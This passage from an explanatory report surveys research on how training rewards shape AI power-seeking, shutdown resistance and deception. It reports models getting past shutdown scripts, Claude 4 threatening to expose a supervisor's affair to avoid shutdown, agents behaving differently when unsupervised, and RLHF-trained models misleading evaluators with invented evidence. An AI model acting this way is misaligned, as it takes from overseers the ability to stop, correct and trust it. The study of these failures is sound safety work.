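| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The definition counts any drop in empowerment, however small, so the differences between the figures are more informative than any single figure. The most striking difference is in the last row, where the assistant serving the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 27 percent of layouts and the assistant serving an inferred goal did so in 96 percent. Both had the same layouts and the same ability to freeze the bystander, so the environment gave them both power over the bystander and the reward determined how often they used it. Yang and colleagues suggest that the assistant serving an inferred goal treats the bystander's movements as interference, which freezing removes.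 The other assistant has less to gain from freezing because the calculation of the user's empowerment already assumes that the bystander moves at random.

Giving the assistant more ability sometimes reduced harm. When the reward was the user's empowerment, letting the assistant move any box from anywhere cut the rate of harm from 56 to 31 percent. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant with more ways to help the user is less likely to get in the bystander's way.

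The assistant caused some of the harm without understanding the bystander. In one layout, the bystander started in a corner behind a box. The user's goal never appeared in that corner, so the assistant learned to leave the box alone, whereas an assistant that moved boxes at random would sometimes have let the bystander out. Like the can-collecting robot, this assistant has only a habit, so a fall in the bystander's influence is weak evidence that the assistant has learned about power.

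Yang and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the user-only reward had led the assistant to disempower the bystander, the combined reward raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent and made no significant difference to it in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. As in the maze, the people in these grids don't learn. They follow a fixed path-planning program, and the bystander never adapts to the assistant.

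### Rewarding an agent for human power

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a reward that would push an AI system to give people options. For each goal g that a person might have, the system estimates V(g), the probability that the person would achieve it if they tried, allowing for the limits of their knowledge and reasoning. The person's power is then

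W = log₂ Σ V(g)²

where the sum runs over all the goals. With three rooms that H can certainly reach, W is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. With one room it is 0. Squaring the probabilities favours reliable options. A choice between two certain outcomes is worth 1 bit, but a choice between two coin tosses with four different results is worth 0, because 4 × ¼ = 1 and log₂ 1 = 0.

The system's reward at each moment, leaving out an exponent that spreads power more evenly over time, is minus the sum of 2^(−W) over everyone concerned. If H is the only person, closing the gate lowers the reward from −1/3 to −1. The sum also protects people with few options. If two people each have two options, taking one from the first person lowers the reward by more than giving the second person any number of new options could raise it.

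Heitzig and Potham tested this reward in a small grid with one human behind a locked door. The robot didn't know where the human wanted to go. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way.

They also list ways in which the reward could go wrong. A robot that predicts it will be very helpful might disable its own pause button, because it can't help anyone while paused. A robot doing research might end up with more power than the people it serves if no one else could use some of its findings. A robot might also encourage people's false beliefs about one another if those beliefs led to more options overall.

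One test with one simulated person gives little evidence of how often such things would happen. But to earn this reward in a varied world, an agent would have to learn which actions open and close people's options. If later training changed its reward, it could use the same knowledge to close them.

### From options to behaviour

Turner and colleagues conjecture, beyond what their theorems prove, that far-sighted optimal agents would tend to gather resources at other agents' expense. Thorstad objects that the theorems concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, which is much less than disempowering people. An agent could put itself in the best position to achieve its goals even if its goal is to save whales. Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people might close off options, for instance by leaving an agent with fewer others to deal with.

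Thorstad then proposes replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent might do nothing but count sheep, and which it can move through freely but never leave. If Dreamland has 99 states, the hallway formula gives it a POWER of 0.99, against 0.75 for three ordinary rooms. If agents tend to go where they have more options, developers could retire an agent by showing it the way to Dreamland. But if a sensible agent would decline because counting one sheep is much like counting another, then the number of states is a poor guide to what agents do, which also weakens the argument about shutdown.

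The objection matters for anyone who uses POWER to check a training environment, because a designer can raise a room's POWER by dividing the room into ten corners and giving each its own random reward. The result therefore depends on which differences between states the designer thinks could matter to a learner's goals.

Thorstad's other main objection concerns the shuffled rewards. He values helping an old lady across the street and abhors robbing her. Swapping those two values would make him a robber, but he doesn't think he came close to becoming one, because he didn't acquire his values at random. Training doesn't assign goals at random either, so an agent that learns from reasonably good examples may be very unlikely to end up with most of the shuffled goals, however many there are.

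*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) extends the theorems to many agents that don't act optimally, provided that changing their settings could redirect them towards other outcomes. This addresses the objection that real agents are not optimal, but it doesn't show which goals training tends to produce. A later theorem on avoiding shutdown in new situations addresses part of that question.

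Tarsney defends a limited version of the claim that power is useful for most goals. He treats an agent's power as the set of probability distributions over outcomes that it can bring about. If one position offers everything that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. Few real choices are like that, since most actions open some possibilities and close others.

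Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict the choices of agents whose goals are unknown. Part of his proof compares two positions in a setting with ten possible outcomes. The first lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 3/12, with 1/12 for each of the rest. An agent that likes everything except one outcome scores 1 in the first position and 0.92 in the second, while an agent that likes only one outcome scores 0.11 in the first and 0.25 in the second. With goals drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, POWER is about 0.55 for the first position and 0.57 for the second, so it ranks the second slightly higher. A different assumption about goals could reverse that ranking.

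The uncertainty matters less when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Tarsney expects most goal-directed agents to find this attractive unless their prospects are already very good or the downside of trying is very large. He thinks the general argument may not help much in predicting what an agent will do in a world like the present one, where even the strongest face many rivals and seeking power is risky.

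In the maze of Harris and Suo, A faces one opponent, H, who never adapts, and nobody punishes A for blocking the corridor. An agent that learned to trap H there would have learned how useful power is against someone who cannot respond.

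## An operator who can switch the learner off

The way training episodes usually end teaches a learner almost nothing about shutdown. A chess game ends at checkmate, and a web-browsing task ends when the learner submits an answer or runs out of steps. Nobody decides to stop the learner, and the next episode starts as if nothing had happened. The step limit is the same whatever the learner does, so at most it can learn to finish in time.

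A learner can even come to favour an early end just because of how its rewards add up. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained small language models to cross an island to a goal, with one point lost per step. Most of the models learned to walk into the water, which ends the episode, because they lost fewer points that way than in a long search. They seem to have mistaken the water for the goal, and their habit of stopping early was not a response to anyone who might stop them.

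To teach a learner about shutdown, an environment needs a stop that reduces the learner's reward, like the operator's switch that cut a ten-step task to three steps. It also needs an operator whose decision depends on events. Suppose the learner in that task can work fast, for 1 point per step, or carefully, for 0.8. Fast work leads to a visible mistake by step 3 in half of the episodes, and careful work never does. If the operator ends a random half of the episodes after step 3, fast work earns 6.5 points on average and careful work earns 5.2. If the operator stops the learner only after a mistake, fast work still earns 6.5 but careful work earns 8. In the second case, the learner earns more if it has learned what the operator reacts to.

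The learner also needs signs of who has authority. If every message telling it to stop came from the operator, it could learn to obey the word "stop" without learning anything about operators. Suppose half of these messages come from strangers, and the learner can still earn 7 points when one arrives. If it obeys a stranger, it loses those 7 points. If it ignores the operator, the operator ends the episode anyway and deducts 5 points. A learner that always obeys loses an average of 3.5 points per message that it could have kept, one that always ignores the messages loses 2.5, and one that checks the sender and obeys only the operator loses none.

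The learner must be able to influence whether the operator switches it off. Proper ways to do this include working carefully, reporting a problem early and explaining why a job needs ten more minutes. If the environment allows only improper ways, such as blocking the switch, those are the only ways that reward can reinforce.

### What the human's decision is worth

An operator's decision can also be useful information for the learner. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that aims to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. The robot is considering an action, and it can carry it out at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off. A robot that is off is worth 0 to the human.

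Suppose the robot's action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the human knows which case it is, she allows the good action and stops the bad one, so waiting for her decision is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot does better by leaving the off switch working, because in 40 percent of cases the human uses it to prevent a loss of 10.

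A robot that is certain the action is worth +10 expects 10 whether it waits or not, so it gains nothing by deferring. The gain from deferring shrinks as the robot grows more confident. If it believes with probability q that the action is good, and q is at least one half, waiting gains 10(1 − q). At 99 percent confidence the gain is 0.1, so if the delay itself reduced the payoff by more than 0.1, acting at once would be better.

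If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, which is more than 2 as long as e is below 0.4. However confident the robot is, waiting is better only if the human errs less often than the robot's own best guess. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic human, whose mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise, and find a similar trade-off. Their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not give the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error, and shows that five statistics are enough to determine the robot's choice.

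These results depend on the human choosing for a reason. If the switch operates at random in half of cases, waiting is worth half of 2, which is less than acting at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show more generally that a robot that treats the human as a chance event never has a positive incentive to wait. An environment with a random off switch therefore cannot teach a learner to value an operator's judgement, however many episodes it runs.

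Designers could use reward to teach the learner to wait for the operator. They would draw a new value for the action in each episode, show it only to the operator, and then reward the learner according to that value. Waiting would earn 6 points per episode against 2 for acting at once, so training would reinforce waiting. This is easy in a simulation. With real people, nobody can calculate the reward, because people cannot write down exactly what they want, which is the problem Hadfield-Menell and colleagues start from. The learner would only have learned to rely on someone better informed, so its reason to wait would weaken as it became a better judge, or came to think it was one.

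### Learning as if nobody interrupts

A designer can try to keep interruptions from affecting what the agent learns, rather than make the operator useful. In 2016, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong set the goal of "safe interruptibility", meaning that an agent neither seeks nor avoids interruptions. In their approach, the operator overrides the agent's actions instead of freezing it in place (Leike, Martic and colleagues, *AI Safety Gridworlds*, 2017).

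Whether an overridden agent learns to avoid the operator depends on its learning algorithm. Suppose a robot can deliver a parcel through a doorway for 10 points or by a longer route for 8. At the doorway, an operator overrides the robot half the time and sends it back, which earns nothing. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, values a place by the best action available there, so it values the doorway at 10 and the robot keeps using it. Sarsa, another standard algorithm, values a place by the action that actually comes next, so it values the doorway at 5 on average and the robot takes the longer route.

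The Q-learning robot overestimates the reward it will get at the doorway, and this error keeps it from avoiding the operator. Its learning method treats each interruption as if it had not happened, so the approach removes the disposition to resist by keeping the robot from learning how much reward interruptions take away. This does not carry over directly to today's language models, because the policy-gradient methods used to train them learn from the returns that actually follow, as Sarsa does. Leike and colleagues note that a simple modification can sometimes make such methods interruptible.

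Leike and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, also built a test in which a robot in a small grid must pass through a narrow corridor to reach a goal. One cell in the corridor has a 50 percent chance of freezing the robot for the rest of the episode. A button off the direct route disables the freezing. Reaching the goal earns 50 points, and each step loses 1, including steps spent frozen. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the grid, lists the direct route as 8 steps and the route via the button as 12.

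The direct route therefore earns 42 points if the robot gets through and about −100 if it freezes until the 100-step limit, an average of −29. The detour to press the button always earns 38, and it would still earn more on average if the chance of freezing were only 3 percent. The designers want the robot to ignore the button, so they grade it on a separate measure, hidden from the robot, that counts only episodes without an interruption. On that measure, the direct route scores 42 and the detour 38.

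Leike and colleagues trained Rainbow and A2C agents on this grid. Rainbow, which is based on Q-learning, allowed the interruptions, but A2C, a policy-gradient method, learned to resist them (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024, *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*).

The grid can teach an agent little about people. In the accompanying story, a warehouse robot must sometimes stop to avoid colliding with workers, but the grid contains no workers, and the interruption happens at random with a 50% chance. An agent can learn that using the button increases its reward, but it cannot learn that anyone wanted it to stop, or why.

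A model can also score well on the test by accident. Çağatan and Zhao gave four language models the same grid, drawn in text characters, without explaining the rules. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41.3 on the hidden measure, close to the maximum. Its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the freezing cell, marked with an I, for an item to collect. It walked in and, when everything stopped, concluded that it had picked up the item.

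Pausing learning whenever the operator presses the button may not stop training from favouring behaviour that makes trials longer. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) explains that if the press ends the trial, the learner still collects less reward than in a trial without a press. The paper proposes moving the interrupted learner into a simulation, where it continues to earn reward as before. A learner trained this way would have a false picture of shutdown, in which pressing the button changes nothing.

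### Training an agent not to care when it stops

An agent that cares when it is shut down has a reason to interfere with the decision to shut it down. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a version of this claim in 2024, which Thorstad (2026) sets out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what it would get with its shutdown button unpressed will reliably keep the button from being pressed, and an agent with the opposite preference will reliably cause it to be pressed.

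Rewarding the learner for compliance does not remove the difficulty. Suppose finishing a job is worth 10 points. If stopping on request is worth 8, the learner gains by preventing the request, and if it is worth 12, the learner gains by provoking one. Only a reward of exactly 10 removes both incentives, and the right reward changes whenever the value of the unfinished work does.

Thorstad replies that preferences can depend on whether someone has made a request. When he tells his dog to drop something it has found on a walk, the dog drops it, though it would otherwise have eaten it. An AI agent might likewise prefer to continue if nobody objects and to stop if somebody does. Thornley assumes that the agent cares only about the results, not about whether anyone has tampered with the button, and Thorstad points out that some natural answers to the theorem reject this assumption.

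Thornley and colleagues try to train agents to have no preference between runs of different lengths. They use simple agents in grids that contain coins and a button that delays the end of the run. In their main example, a run lasts four steps, or eight if the agent presses the button. The agent can reach a coin worth 2 in four steps and a coin worth 3 in eight. Agents rewarded with the value of the coins they collect learn to press the button almost every time.

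The alternative reward groups 64 runs in the same grid into a series. In run number i, a coin of value c pays

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here N is the number of earlier runs in the series that had the same length as this one, k is the number of possible lengths, m is the most the agent could have collected in a run of this length, and λ is 0.9. Dividing by m gives the best short run and the best long run the same value. The other factor lowers the reward for any length the agent has already chosen often. After two long runs, for example, a third long run gets 0.9 times the normal reward, and a short run gets about 1.11 times the normal reward.

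The agent cannot see where it is in the series, so it can't alternate between short and long runs. Ignoring the discount on later reward, an agent that always chose the long run and collected the best coin every time would earn about 18.8 over the 64 runs, while one that chose each run's length at random, with equal chances, would earn about 66.9. Thornley and colleagues prove that the best policy under this reward is to choose the length this way and then collect as much as possible in the time available.

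The trained agents came close to this. They pressed the button about half of the time, went to the coin worth 3 if they had pressed it and the coin worth 2 if they had not, and learned to collect coins about as quickly as the ordinary agents. Only the reward differed between the two groups; the grid, button and coins were the same. An environment with a switch can therefore teach indifference to it as well as resistance. The indifferent agents had still learned to use the extra time, since they changed their route when they had it.

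Thornley and colleagues expect agents of this kind not to interfere with shutdown outside the training environment. They compare an agent that is indifferent to how long it runs, but spends resources to avoid shutdown, to someone who agrees to settle a question with a coin toss and then pays to bias the coin. They argue that general training should discourage such self-defeating behaviour, though they call this part of their case somewhat speculative.

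Because they are indifferent, the trained agents collect coins worth an average of 2.5 points per run, compared with 3 for agents that always press the button. Thornley and colleagues measure usefulness relative to the chosen length, so this loss doesn't lower the agents' usefulness score. They also argue that an agent working in an uncertain world would seldom face such a clear choice between a short run and a long one. Thorstad thinks that technical solutions to the shutdown problem reduce performance a lot, and that evidence about how common resistance is should decide whether the loss is worth accepting.

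The group has since moved from lookup tables to neural networks. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained agents on many grids and tested them on new ones. On the new grids, the indifferent agents were 11 or 18 percent more useful than ordinary agents, depending on the training algorithm, perhaps because choosing at random kept them from fitting the training grids too closely.

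The most recent version, *Towards shutdownable agents*, also covers two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In training, each prompt described a task and offered four options: a good and a bad way to spend a short run, and a good and a bad way to spend a long one. The test prompts added an option to give up some reward to make a later shutdown more likely. Suppose, for example, that a short run earns 10 points, a long run earns 20, and each is equally likely, for an average of 15. The model can raise the chance of a long run to 90 percent, but the runs then earn only 9 and 18. The average rises to 17.1, so a model that maximises its score will take this option. An indifferent model will not, because it would score lower at either run length.

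Training lowered the average probability of choosing to influence shutdown from 62 to 30 percent for Qwen and from 42 to 23 percent for Llama. The share of prompts on which influencing shutdown was the most likely choice fell from 59 to 1 percent for Qwen and from 53 percent to zero for Llama. Llama also became less likely to influence shutdown in cases where doing so earned a higher reward at every length, so it had partly learned to avoid such options in general.

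In the grids, the button delays a clock, and no operator presses anything. An earlier version of the language-model experiment used prompts in which a smaller Llama model could influence a human overseer to let it run longer, and training cut how often it did so from 91 to 47 percent. But the overseer was a description in a prompt and made no decisions that the model could learn to predict.

### Environments in which obedience pays

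Another proposal makes listening to an operator the best way to earn reward. In one design, a planner and a worker share the same reward. The planner receives detailed instructions for a task it cannot carry out alone. The worker can act but sees only short commands from the planner. The task and the reward change partway through, so the worker has to keep listening. If the task gives 1 point per step for ten steps and changes after step 5, a worker that follows only the first command earns 5 points, and one that follows both earns 10. Training would pair each worker with many planners so that it doesn't learn just one planner's habits.

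Like the human in the off-switch game, the planner knows something relevant to the reward that the worker doesn't. The design extends that advantage to every kind of command. A related version places people, or characters they control, in a large simulated world and gives learners large rewards for following their instructions. These instructions should often conflict with other goals the learners have developed, such as hoarding supplies. Otherwise, a learner could earn the reward for obedience while still pursuing those goals.

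A worker trained in this way might learn to obey the artificial planners it has met but not people, who behave very differently. Or it might learn to obey because obedience keeps it operating, and that reason would disappear once its operation no longer depended on obeying. Either worker would get full marks in training. Adding conflicts between obedience and other rewards makes the second kind of worker easier to find, but only for conflicts the designers thought to include.

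Gupta (2020), in *Obedience-based Multi-Agent Cooperation for Sequential Social Dilemmas*, tested a related, more limited idea. Agents sent one another commands at every step and earned reward for following commands and for giving commands that others followed. This improved coordination in games where each agent's self-interest harms the group. But any agent could command any other, so the experiment offers little evidence about obedience to one party with special authority.

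### How language models respond to a stop

Developers have not published environments like these from the training of their leading models, but researchers have tested how the finished models respond to shutdown. In a study that Thorstad describes, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) asked thirteen models to work through a list of maths problems. Partway through, each model learned that asking for the next problem would trigger a script to shut it down. Three of the most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got past the shutdown and went on to later problems in 88 to 95 percent of runs.

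The prompt had not included an instruction to allow the shutdown. When it did, the rate fell to 2 percent for o3 and to zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to accept shutdown even if it interfered with the task left the rate at 67 percent, and telling it that shutdown took priority over every other instruction lowered the rate to 2 percent.

*Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs* (Schlatter et al.) attributes the resistance to unfinished work. Training on task completion could explain this effect. Developers often reward models for solving maths and coding problems, and a model may have to get around a broken tool or a missing file to earn any reward. It is never rewarded for letting someone stop it halfway. Training would then reinforce working around obstacles, and the model would treat a shutdown notice as another obstacle. If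 so, a model could resist shutdown without having learned anything about shutdown in training.

Follow-up work by Google DeepMind's interpretability team fits the account fairly well. When the team told three leading models exactly how to allow the shutdown, which was to ask for the next task as usual, the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when the models were told that they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system, which should have increased the resistance if they had been trying to preserve themselves.

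Thorstad regards Schlatter and colleagues' study as weak evidence about catastrophe. It covered one task with no significant harm at stake, and once the prompt told models to allow shutdown, one of the thirteen accounted for most of the remaining resistance. He also argues that the models had been told to finish a task and had no reason to think shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. These points count against reading the result as a general drive for survival, but less against the worry that a model may resist shutdown in order to finish its task.

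*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, October 2026) tested a much wider range of situations. The method cuts off a recording of a working agent at a chosen point, inserts a request to stop and records what the model does next. The requests included a plain order to stop, a production emergency, a scheduled shutdown, a cancelled task and a warning that the model had almost reached its text limit. Seven models faced six kinds of request at ten points in each of 150 recordings, for a total of 63,000 tests. The models could ask to have a request's digital signature checked to confirm that it came from their trusted operator.

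On average, models failed to comply in 0.8 percent of tests on SWE-bench Verified (bug-fixing tasks), 3.6 percent on Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks), and 1.4 percent on SWE-chat (real developers' conversations with coding assistants). But rates differed widely between models. Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply in 11.7 percent of the Terminal-Bench 2 tests, while four of the seven models stayed at or below 1.1 percent on both SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.

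Biyani and colleagues also sent the requests as plain text, with no trusted operator and no way to check a signature. In another test, they planted a fake stop order in files and query results that the models read while working. The right response was to carry on. The table shows the results on Terminal-Bench tasks.

| Model | Failed to stop, signature check available | Failed to stop, no check | Stopped for a planted order, out of 32 |
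|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

Without the check, the models that stopped most readily for genuine requests also tended to stop for fakes. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of the 32 planted orders. Qwen stopped for none of them, but it also ignored almost half of the genuine requests. A model that cannot tell who is speaking must obey some fake orders or ignore some genuine ones, like the learner that receives stop messages from both its operator and strangers.

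The first two columns are only loosely comparable. The runs without the check tested each request at one point per task instead of ten. The version with the check also named a trusted operator and reminded the models that they could verify the request, and either of these could have made stopping more likely. In the developers' conversations, 61 percent of the failures to comply came after the model had checked the signature and learned that the request was genuine.

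Some of the models' stated reasons support the task-completion account. In 26 percent of the failures to comply in the developers' conversations, the model put the task first, and in another 8 percent it said the work was nearly finished. When warned that its budget was almost gone, Kimi decided to work faster: "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". In all three settings, models were most likely to comply when they learned from the request that the task had been cancelled, which left them nothing to complete.

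On Terminal-Bench tasks, the most common stated reason, at 39 percent, was that the request looked suspicious. This could come from training that teaches models to distrust instructions hidden in files and web pages, which is useful when the instruction is fake. Biyani and colleagues caution that stated reasons do not establish a model's underlying motivation, and models gave no reason for half of the failures on the bug-fixing tasks.

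The tests show what finished models do, but not which part of training caused it. Completion training, training against hidden instructions, and stories in the pretraining data could each produce a refusal to stop. To separate them, researchers would have to train copies of one model on the same tasks and vary only whether an operator sometimes stops the work. The models may also have behaved differently because they recognised a test. Outside AI judges gave the bug-fixing transcripts an average score of 0.95 for looking like an evaluation, compared with 0.79 for the developers' conversations.

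ShutdownMod begins when the shutdown request arrives, so a model that talked its operator out of ever sending one would count as fully compliant. An earlier experiment at Anthropic gave the model a chance to influence its operator before the shutdown. Claude 4 read fictional emails implying that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. The emails gave the model the facts about this supervisor, but it already had to know how such a threat might affect a person.

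## People who judge the learner and can be persuaded

An operator's decision to stop a system and a reviewer's grade both depend on what that person believes about the system. If a learner can change those beliefs, it can change the operator's decision without touching the off switch. So oversight and persuasion are best treated together.

### What the judge has to be like

Suppose a learner repairs machines and sends each one to an inspector with a written note. A pass earns 10 points. A careful repair always passes but takes time worth 3 points, so it earns 7. A careless repair passes only if the inspector doesn't open the machine.

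If she opens every machine, careless work earns nothing and the note makes no difference. If she opens half of them, careless work earns 5 on average, which is still less than 7. If she opens fewer than 30 percent, careless work earns more. The learner therefore has a reason to work out what she checks only if she sees some but not all of the work and her verdict affects the learner's reward.

To learn persuasion, the learner also needs an inspector who responds to what the learner writes. Suppose a long, reassuring note cuts the share of machines she opens from half to a fifth. Careless work with such a note earns a reward of 8, so training will favour doing careless work and writing a reassuring note about it.

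The judges must also differ from case to case, or the learner could use the same kind of note every time. Suppose a second inspector works half of the shifts, distrusts long notes and opens 80 percent of the machines that come with one. Careless work with a long note now averages 5 points, and careful work still earns 7. A learner that checks who is on duty can average 7.5 by doing careless work with a long note for the first inspector and careful work for the second.

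Only misleading notes increase the learner's score in this example, but a designer could make honest ones increase it too. If inspectors wrongly rejected a fifth of careful repairs because of an unfamiliar part, careful work would earn 5 points without an explanation and 7 with one.

Scripted characters usually fall short of these requirements. A scripted inspector might skip the check whenever a note contains the words "fully tested". A learner that explores enough will find those words and earn full reward from then on, without learning how to persuade anyone. A human inspector who had found three faulty machines that morning would stop trusting the words, and the learner's training would not have prepared it for that. To teach persuasion, an environment needs judges whose reactions depend on what they know, want and remember. Language models that play people come closer, because they can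 respond to almost anything the learner writes. But if the same model plays the judge in every episode and never learns from being fooled, the learner can exploit its quirks in the same way.

### Noticing when nobody is watching

In 2017, Leike and colleagues built a small test of whether an agent behaves differently when it is unsupervised. The agent crosses a grid for the same rewards as in their shutdown test, but the direct path runs over a tile that the designers want it to avoid. A supervisor is present in each episode with 50% probability, and the agent can see whether one is there. The agent loses 30 points for stepping on the tile when supervised and none otherwise.

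*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* reports that the direct path earns 47 points without a supervisor and 17 with one, while the detour always earns 41. If a supervisor is present half the time, an agent that always takes the detour averages 41 and one that takes it only under supervision averages 44, so the reward favours the behaviour the test is meant to catch. The hidden score deducts 30 points for the direct path whether or not a supervisor is present. On that score, the agent that takes the detour only under supervision averages 29, and the one that always takes it averages 41.

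Both agents that Leike and colleagues trained learned to take the short path when the supervisor was absent. The researchers compare this to diesel cars that behaved differently when they detected an emissions test. They expected the result because nothing in the agents' reward discouraged it.

The agents could learn this only because they could see whether the supervisor was there. If they couldn't see this, the direct path would be worth 47 − 30p, where p is the chance of supervision, and the detour would be better whenever p was above 20 percent. Leike and colleagues suggest random inspections for this reason.

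The supervisor in this grid is only a signal, and the agent can't affect whether it appears or what it punishes, so the agent can learn to predict oversight but not to influence it. Leike and colleagues mention a variant by Stuart Armstrong in which the supervisor sees part of the grid and the agent can block its view, but the agent still can't persuade the supervisor.

The four language models that Çağatan and Zhao tested on this grid probably weren't behaving opportunistically, although their results looked that way. GPT-5-mini, for example, averaged 28.1 points on the visible reward and 13.4 on the hidden score. An agent that ignored the supervisor and always took the short path would average 32 and 17, which is almost the same gap. Çağatan and Zhao report that the models took the short path whether or not a supervisor was present.

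They then trained smaller models by reward. Two of three runs with a 7-billion-parameter model ended at about 25 visible points and 10 hidden points, which again fits a model that ignores the supervisor. A 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 visible and 25 hidden. A model that ignores the supervisor can't average more than 32 visible points, so this one had probably begun to avoid the tile when it was watched. Its training was stopped early because of cost.

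### When people give the reward

Training on human ratings gives the agent a judge it can persuade, even if nobody planned to teach persuasion. The rater usually sees the finished answer but not the work behind it, and the rating determines the reward, directly or indirectly. Wording affects what raters think, and raters differ.

Raters also differ in ways that a model could learn. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined two collections of ratings used for this kind of training. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. They found that the inconsistencies leaned in particular directions, which a learner can pick up, whereas random inconsistencies would mostly cancel out over many ratings.

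However, a model in training normally doesn't know who will rate it. As Williams, Carroll and colleagues point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), it can learn only what works on raters in general. The main exception is a rater who chats with the model first and reveals something about themselves, as ordinary users who rate a chatbot's replies often do.

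Ajeya Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, argues that human feedback on a wide range of difficult tasks would reward an accurate model of the people who give it. She imagines a system called Alex that first learns to predict text and video and to imitate people using computers, and then earns reward for work ranging from maths puzzles to business advice. From every rating, Alex learns something about what the raters look for, what they don't understand and which biases they have. She compares Alex to a literature student who knows how the professor's politics affect the marks.

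Raters also make systematic mistakes, and when they do, an answer that fits the mistake gets more reward than a true one. If the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, Alex would have lost reward for reporting that the Earth goes round the Sun. A model that knows its raters well can therefore get more reward than one that is simply honest. Cotra calls the resulting strategy "playing the training game". The model tries to look as good as possible to its raters and knowingly disregards what they intended whenever that gets more reward.

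In the essay's *Appendices*, Cotra considers whether better judges would solve the problem. For example, Alex might answer questions for people who think the Earth is flat while better-informed people grade its honesty. Cotra expects this to stop some deception, but Alex would realise that there is always a best-informed judge the developers can provide, and it would try to please that judge. A wide variety of raters would make Alex less certain who was judging and so less likely to risk a lie, but it could still look for clues, and flattery works on most people. The variety might even sharpen its skill at reading situations, because it would benefit from working out who was judging.

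Other researchers had suggested to Cotra that honesty may be easier to reach through training than deception, or that a model might learn early on that tricks are bad and keep that attitude. Cotra allows that the first effect could matter if honesty earned almost as much reward as deception, but she thinks people's blind spots are too large for the rewards to be that close. Her argument assumes a developer that takes only the obvious precautions, which she offers as a starting point, not a forecast. She also wrote that the models of 2022 lacked the understanding of their own situation that the strategy requires, so researchers could learn little about it from experiments on them.

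### Learning what people miss

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested a modest part of this argument on real people. They trained 7-billion-parameter models by reward on two tasks. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the second, a model wrote a program to solve a given problem. People then judged outputs from before and after training without being told which were which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question, and ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes per program. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

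Each question-answering model trained on rewards from one of two systems that predicted human judgements. One system had learned from users' votes in Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, and the other from careful evaluations of similar arguments.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' verdicts that were wrong | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
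| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, earlier evaluations | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training on the earlier evaluations barely made the models more correct in any of the three cases, but afterwards people judged their answers less accurately than they would have by tossing a coin. The readers used their full three minutes both times and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code, so they hadn't become lazy. The trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers, backed them with more convincing evidence, some of it invented, and wrote faulty programs that passed the evaluators' own checks.

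Imperfect rewards seem to be the cause. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

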